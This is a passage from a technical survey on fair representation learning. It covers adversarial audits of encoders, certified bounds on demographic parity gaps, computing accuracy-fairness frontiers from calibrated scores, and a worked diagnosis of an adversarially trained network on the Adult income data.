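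| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99 | 66.68 | 74.50 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90 | 50.00 | 85.18 |
| LAFTR | 86.09 | 72.05 | 84.58 |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.43 | – | 59.56 |

LAFTR, the encoder of Madras and colleagues, was trained against an adversary with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, while the stronger adversary had three layers of 200. For the other two encoders, simple preprocessing of the codes was enough to improve the attack. By the weaker test, MaxEnt-ARL hides S completely and is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than fair normalizing flows. If the figures are balanced accuracies, the stronger test implies that a hostile user of MaxEnt-ARL can create a gap of at least 70 points.

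Cerrato and colleagues ran a far larger audit, with 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 fits of automated machine learning (AutoML), which searches over model types and settings. For each of the eight encoders on each of the six datasets, they split the data 15 times and tried 100 settings per split. They then retrained the best version with weights on fairness from 0 to 1 and used AutoML to predict S from the codes of people held out of training.

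At high weights, AutoML did little better than guessing on encoders that add randomness or round their output to a few values. On the four other encoders, all deterministic, it stayed well above guessing at many or all weights. These four include the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, which originally assigned prototypes at random, but the software Cerrato and colleagues used returns the same continuous numbers every time. Cerrato and colleagues chose each encoder's settings for accuracy, with no weight on fairness, so other settings might remove more information.

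On the ProPublica crime data, one encoder's own classifier made fair decisions even though the encoder's codes still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when the sensitive attribute S and the label Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly also tends to treat the groups alike. The parity gap of a single classifier is therefore a poor measure of how much the codes reveal about S.

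The adversary should also be at least as flexible as the models a user might train. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, the score of 0.542 for predicting the sensitive attribute came from a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the code's coordinates. A random forest might predict the attribute more accurately.

### Certificates for the worst user

Testing an encoding against an adversary can't prove that it is safe. A certificate is an upper limit on d that holds for every user, including one with a better model than the bureau's.

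Balunović and colleagues obtain one with normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that give exact probabilities. They train a separate network for each group. To find how common a code is in a group, they run that group's network backwards to recover the original record, take the record's probability density, and correct for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around it. They estimate d by comparing the worst user's acceptance rates on sampled records from each group. By their formula, about 87,000 samples per group are enough to say with 95% confidence that d exceeds the estimate by at most one percentage point.

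Neither network gives two people in the same group the same code, but records from different groups can still share a code. A deterministic encoder can therefore hide S if it uses S to choose the network. Cerrato and colleagues' impossibility result concerns a single one-to-one map applied to everyone.

The weak point is that the bureau has to estimate the density of the original records. If each group's estimated distribution is within a total variation distance η of the true one, the certificate must be raised by 2η. Balunović and colleagues concede that computing such constants is often intractable. In their experiments, neural networks trained to attack the real codes stayed within the calculated limit. This is encouraging, but the experiments again test only one kind of adversary.

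Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid density estimation by allowing only a finite number of codes. Their encoder is a decision tree, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same code. The certificate then needs little more than counting:

1. Fix the encoder and set aside people who played no part in training it.
2. Count the members of each group in each leaf, and calculate a high-confidence upper limit on each group's share there.
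3. Assume that the worst user guesses the overrepresented group in every leaf. Average that user's balanced accuracy over the leaves, using the upper limits, and add a margin for uncertainty about the leaves' sizes.
4. Convert the resulting balanced accuracy B into a gap of 2B − 1.

All the limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. They require no assumption about the shape of the data or the user's model, but the sample must come from the population on which the bureau will use the encoder.

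The certificate gives a looser limit when data are scarce. Take the timid encoder from the loan example, which has two codes and a true d of 25 points. Suppose the bureau knows that the groups are equal in size, and uses 800 applicants for the second step and another 800 for the margin in the third. The certificate is then about 37 points. With 80,000 applicants in each sample, it would be about 26. More leaves also make the certificate looser, because each leaf holds fewer people.

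On the Health data, the insurance and medical records described earlier, a classifier trained on the codes from one tree encoder had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap of 26.2 points. The certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half to be accurate and half to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had parity gaps below the certificate, but some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier.

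Luo and colleagues warn that overfitting can make a limit calculated on training and validation data too low. Their held-out test, described earlier, also works for continuous codes. Anyone who averages accuracy over the runs that pass the test should report how many failed.

An adversary and a certificate together bracket d, and therefore the baseline. To close the gap by one more percentage point, a bank can change its decisions for one percent of the smaller group, and each changed decision adds at most one mistake. Each point cut from the gap therefore raises the optimal error E(d) by at most one point times the smaller group's share of the population. In the Health example, d lies between 26.2 and 39.1 points, so the baseline can vary by at most about 6.5 percentage points, because the smaller group is never more than half the population.

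### Computing the frontier from scores

Kozdoba and colleagues compute the frontier without training an encoder. They start from a theorem that an optimal representation never needs to merge two different scores from the same group into one code, which keeps the problem small.

Suppose a code contains people from group a with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The bureau can split the code in two, one for each score, and divide the code's members from group b between them at random in the same proportion. Both new codes have the same mix of groups as the original, so the total variation distance stays the same, and separating the scores can't raise the error. Each code therefore needs at most one score from each group.

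The algorithm in the 2025 revision of the paper has these steps:

1. For each group separately, train a model to predict Y and calibrate it. Kozdoba and colleagues use boosted decision trees, followed by isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the observed outcomes.
2. Divide the scores from 0 to 1 into L bins. Record what share of each group falls into each bin, and choose one score to represent the bin.
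3. For every pair of bins, one from each group, create k possible codes. The unknowns are the probabilities with which people in each bin receive each code.
4. Choose those probabilities to minimise the average error over all codes, while keeping the total variation distance between the groups below a limit γ.
5. Repeat the fourth step for other values of γ to trace the frontier.

The experiments use k = 5 because the best solution may combine the same two bins in several different proportions. With 20 bins, there are 2,000 codes and 4,000 unknown probabilities, regardless of how many people or features are in the data.

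The loan example has one bin for group a and two for group b. With a 25-point limit, the solution puts 75% of group a in the same code as group b's applicants with long histories, and the other 25% in the same code as those with short histories. The first code covers 62.5% of all applicants, with a score of 0.65, and the second covers 37.5%, with a score of 0.25. The error is 0.625 · 0.35 + 0.375 · 0.25 = 0.3125, as before.

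At exact parity, each code must contain equal shares of both groups, so its score depends only on which bins it combines. The only unknown is how many people to match between each pair of bins. This is an optimal transport problem, which a linear program solves exactly. A looser limit lets the proportions vary too, which makes this a concave minimisation problem. The minimum lies at a corner of the permitted region, but a solver can stop at a corner that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Kozdoba and colleagues saw no sign of this with their solver, and note that slower branch-and-bound methods guarantee the global minimum.

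The paper compared its frontier with five encoders: CVIB, FCRL, sIPM, fair normalizing flows and FARE. It used Health and two versions of ACSIncome, which is income data from US census surveys, one for California and one for the whole country. At almost every level of fairness, the frontier was at least as accurate as the best encoder. The results appear in a plot, without a table of accuracy gaps, so the paper ranks the encoders but doesn't quantify how much accuracy each one loses.

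The plot also measures unfairness by statistical parity distance, which describes one classifier's decisions. The least fair classifier that could be built on the same codes may have a larger gap. If it does, the encoder should be compared with the frontier at that larger gap, where the error is lower. The encoder then adds more error than its distance from the plotted frontier suggests.

In another test on the Adult, ProPublica and law school admissions data, two widely used fair-classification methods were considerably less accurate than the frontier. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that leading methods come close to the maximum, but the methods and data preparation differ. Kozdoba and colleagues have released their algorithm as a Python package, FairPareto, which also accepts scores from models trained on images or text.

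If only the error rate matters, the group-specific thresholds described earlier are a simpler way to compute the same frontier. Sharma and colleagues use one part of the sample to estimate the thresholds and another to estimate the resulting error and gap. On the Adult dataset, even with noisy scores from a logistic regression, their estimated errors were lower than those of every fair-classification method they compared.

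### Measuring the error on Z

When there are finitely many codes, the best classifier on Z predicts the majority label for each code, and the bureau can estimate its error by counting. Continuous codes require several kinds of model, tuned as carefully as the baseline. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* trains a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each representation and on the raw features. A weak classifier on Z makes the estimated cost of the encoder too high, while a weak fair classifier on the original records makes it too low.

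FARE also shows that an encoder can reduce accuracy even when the fairness limit is too loose to do so. Jovanović and colleagues found that the most accurate tree encoders were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier on the unencoded data. The price of fairness is zero here, so the gap comes from grouping people into a finite number of leaves, and more data did not reduce it.

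The error bars should reflect that the cost is a difference. If the baseline is an actual fair classifier, the bureau can test it on the same people as the classifier on Z. If there are 15,000 test records and the two classifiers disagree about 5% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. It would be about 0.4 points if the bureau tested them on separate samples of that size and both had error rates near 15%.

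This covers only the sampling error in the test. To include variation in training, the bureau has to repeat the whole procedure on new splits, including training the encoder and the adversary. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) constructs confidence intervals for the frontier itself. It trains a single model that can produce the whole curve, then widens the intervals to account for finite samples and the model's failure to reach the optimum.

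### The limits set by the data and by the labels

A large distance from perfect accuracy doesn't mean that the encoder is at fault, because the records may not contain enough information. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, separate the two problems by defining two frontiers:

- The data-space trade-off is the best that any encoder and classifier can do with the features X.
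- The label-space trade-off is the best that anyone could do with an ideal representation, which may depend directly on Y and S.

Results beyond the label-space trade-off are impossible. Those between the two trade-offs would require better data, and the rest are possible with the existing data.

In the loan example under exact parity, someone who knew in advance who would repay could reach an error of 0.25, while the lowest fair error possible with the actual records is 0.375. The constant code has an error of 0.5. A better encoder could remove 0.125 of that error, and only this part, the distance to the data-space trade-off, belongs to the cost of fair representation. Removing another 0.125 would require a more informative credit history.

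To estimate the trade-offs for images, Dehdashtian and colleagues train a feature extractor together with a fair encoder. The encoder uses a closed-form solution like that of Sadeghi and colleagues, extended to equal opportunity and equalized odds. They then train a new classifier on the encoder's output and repeat the process for different weights on fairness. The resulting curve shows what one trained system can achieve, so a better system could achieve better trade-offs.

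They then compared the curves with fair-representation methods and more than 1,000 pre-trained image models, about 900 supervised and 100 zero-shot (used without training on the task). Most were far from the estimated trade-offs, across several datasets and prediction tasks. Most of these models were built for general use, without a fairness limit. Their distance from the curve shows how much room there was for improvement in 2024, but not how much performance is lost when someone designs an encoder to meet a fairness limit.

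Later evaluations have mostly used tabular data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* compares its encodings with two older methods on income data from Alabama, with gender, race and age as sensitive attributes. To isolate the cost of the encoding, one would still have to add a frontier to this comparison.

### A worked diagnosis on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income on Adult, while an adversary tried to predict sex from the last of these layers. They increased the adversary's weight and tested each version on 15,060 people:

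| Adversary's weight | Error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Up to a weight of 5, the network becomes much fairer with little loss of accuracy. The gap falls by about 16 percentage points and the error rises by 0.9. Between 5 and 50, the error rises by another 3.5 points and the gap falls by only 0.4. That fall may be noise, because the standard error of each gap is about 0.7 points if women are about a third of the test set, as they are of the whole dataset, and acceptance rates are around 20%. The 3.5-point rise in error is far too large to be sampling noise in the test.

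Zhao and Gordon regard the results as consistent with their theory, which predicts higher errors for fairer representations. But fairness can't explain most of the last increase. Start from the version with a weight of 5 and accept more women at random until both groups have the same acceptance rate. This changes the decision for 3.2% of women. Women are 32.7% of the population, so the error rises by at most 1.05 points, to less than 0.177. The optimal fair classifier at exact parity therefore has an error below 0.177, and looser limits can only lower it. (This assumes that the classifier may use sex.)

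At a weight of 50, the network's error is therefore at least 2.4 points above the frontier, whatever the worst user's gap is. Fairness can't account for this excess error, which must come from the encoder removing information unnecessarily or from training that didn't find the best final classifier.

The table doesn't distinguish between these, because it gives the parity gap of only one classifier. The adversary acts on all 100 features in the last hidden layer, so a weight of 50 may have removed far more information about sex than a weight of 5, even though the decisions about income became hardly any fairer. In that case, the larger weight added error but also improved protection against hostile users.

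A simple alternative provides a benchmark for how much protection a weight of 50 should give. Suppose the bureau gives a random share t of people a blank code and everyone else the code from the network with a weight of 5. This multiplies the worst user's gap by 1 − t. About 24.6% of people in the dataset have a high income, so a user who predicts a low income for everyone with a blank code is wrong about 24.6% of them. With t = 0.44, the overall error is 0.201, the same as at a weight of 50. The heavier weight is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the total variation distance to less than 56% of its value at a weight of 5.

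Two further experiments would settle the diagnosis. The first is an audit with a strong adversary to estimate d at both weights. The second is to train new classifiers on the frozen features to test whether those features still contain the information about income. If the error at a weight of 50 fell back to about 0.17, the original final layer caused the extra error. If it stayed near 0.20 for every kind of classifier, the encoder probably removed the information.

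### How an estimate can go wrong

Poor calibration can bias the estimated cost in either direction. Suppose a model gives people a score of 0.9 when only 80% of them have Y = 1. The best error for these people, calculated from the scores, is 10%, but the actual figure is 20%, so the frontier looks too accurate and the encoder's cost is overestimated. A calibrated model that misses useful features makes the cost look too low. Binning also adds error. With 20 bins and an arbitrary score for each, the estimated frontier can be off by up to 5 percentage points, so it is better to use the average outcome in each bin. It also helps to apply the estimated fair thresholds to held-out people and count the mistakes, because, apart from sampling noise, no classifier that meets the limit can have an error below the true frontier.

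Small groups make the estimates in every step less reliable. Sharma and colleagues bound the average error of their estimated parity thresholds. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample, with μ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.20 with 2,000 scores and 0.012 with 20,000. Small groups can also make a fair encoder look unfair. If an encoder spreads both groups evenly over 100 codes, the true total variation distance is zero, but the distance estimated from a sample of 500 people from each group will typically be about 0.25. The bureau can avoid this by choosing the worst user's rule on one half of the sample and measuring its gap on the other.

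Local optima can affect both the frontier and the encoder. If the frontier solver stops too early, E(d) is too high and the cost looks too low. For the error rate, the bureau can check the solver's answer against the threshold rule. To test encoder training, Balunović and colleagues built an artificial problem with a known answer. Each group consists of two clouds of points, and flipping the signs of one group's coordinates makes the groups indistinguishable while leaving the target almost perfectly predictable. In 100 runs from different random starts, adversarial training rarely found a truly fair encoding, so a poor result from such training is weak evidence of the lowest cost any encoder could reach.

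Readers of published comparisons can easily miss that some methods use S and others don't. The frontier of Kozdoba and colleagues is group-aware because it uses a separate model for each group. Fair normalizing flows also need S to choose the right network, but FARE's encoder takes only X. Some of FARE's distance from the frontier may therefore come from its encoder not using S. A bureau that can't use S when it encodes new records needs a group-blind frontier as well.

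Methods that meet the same stated limit on unfairness may still be compared at different levels of unfairness. Jovanović and colleagues reused encoders trained on Health for new tasks, and reported the best accuracy with a measured parity gap of at most 20 points. On one task, FARE reached 73.2% and sIPM 76.6%. But FARE's certified upper bound on the gap for that result was 72 points, and sIPM has no certificate. The 20-point limit applied only to the classifiers they trained, so the results don't show how much accuracy either encoder would lose if every user's classifier had to meet that limit.
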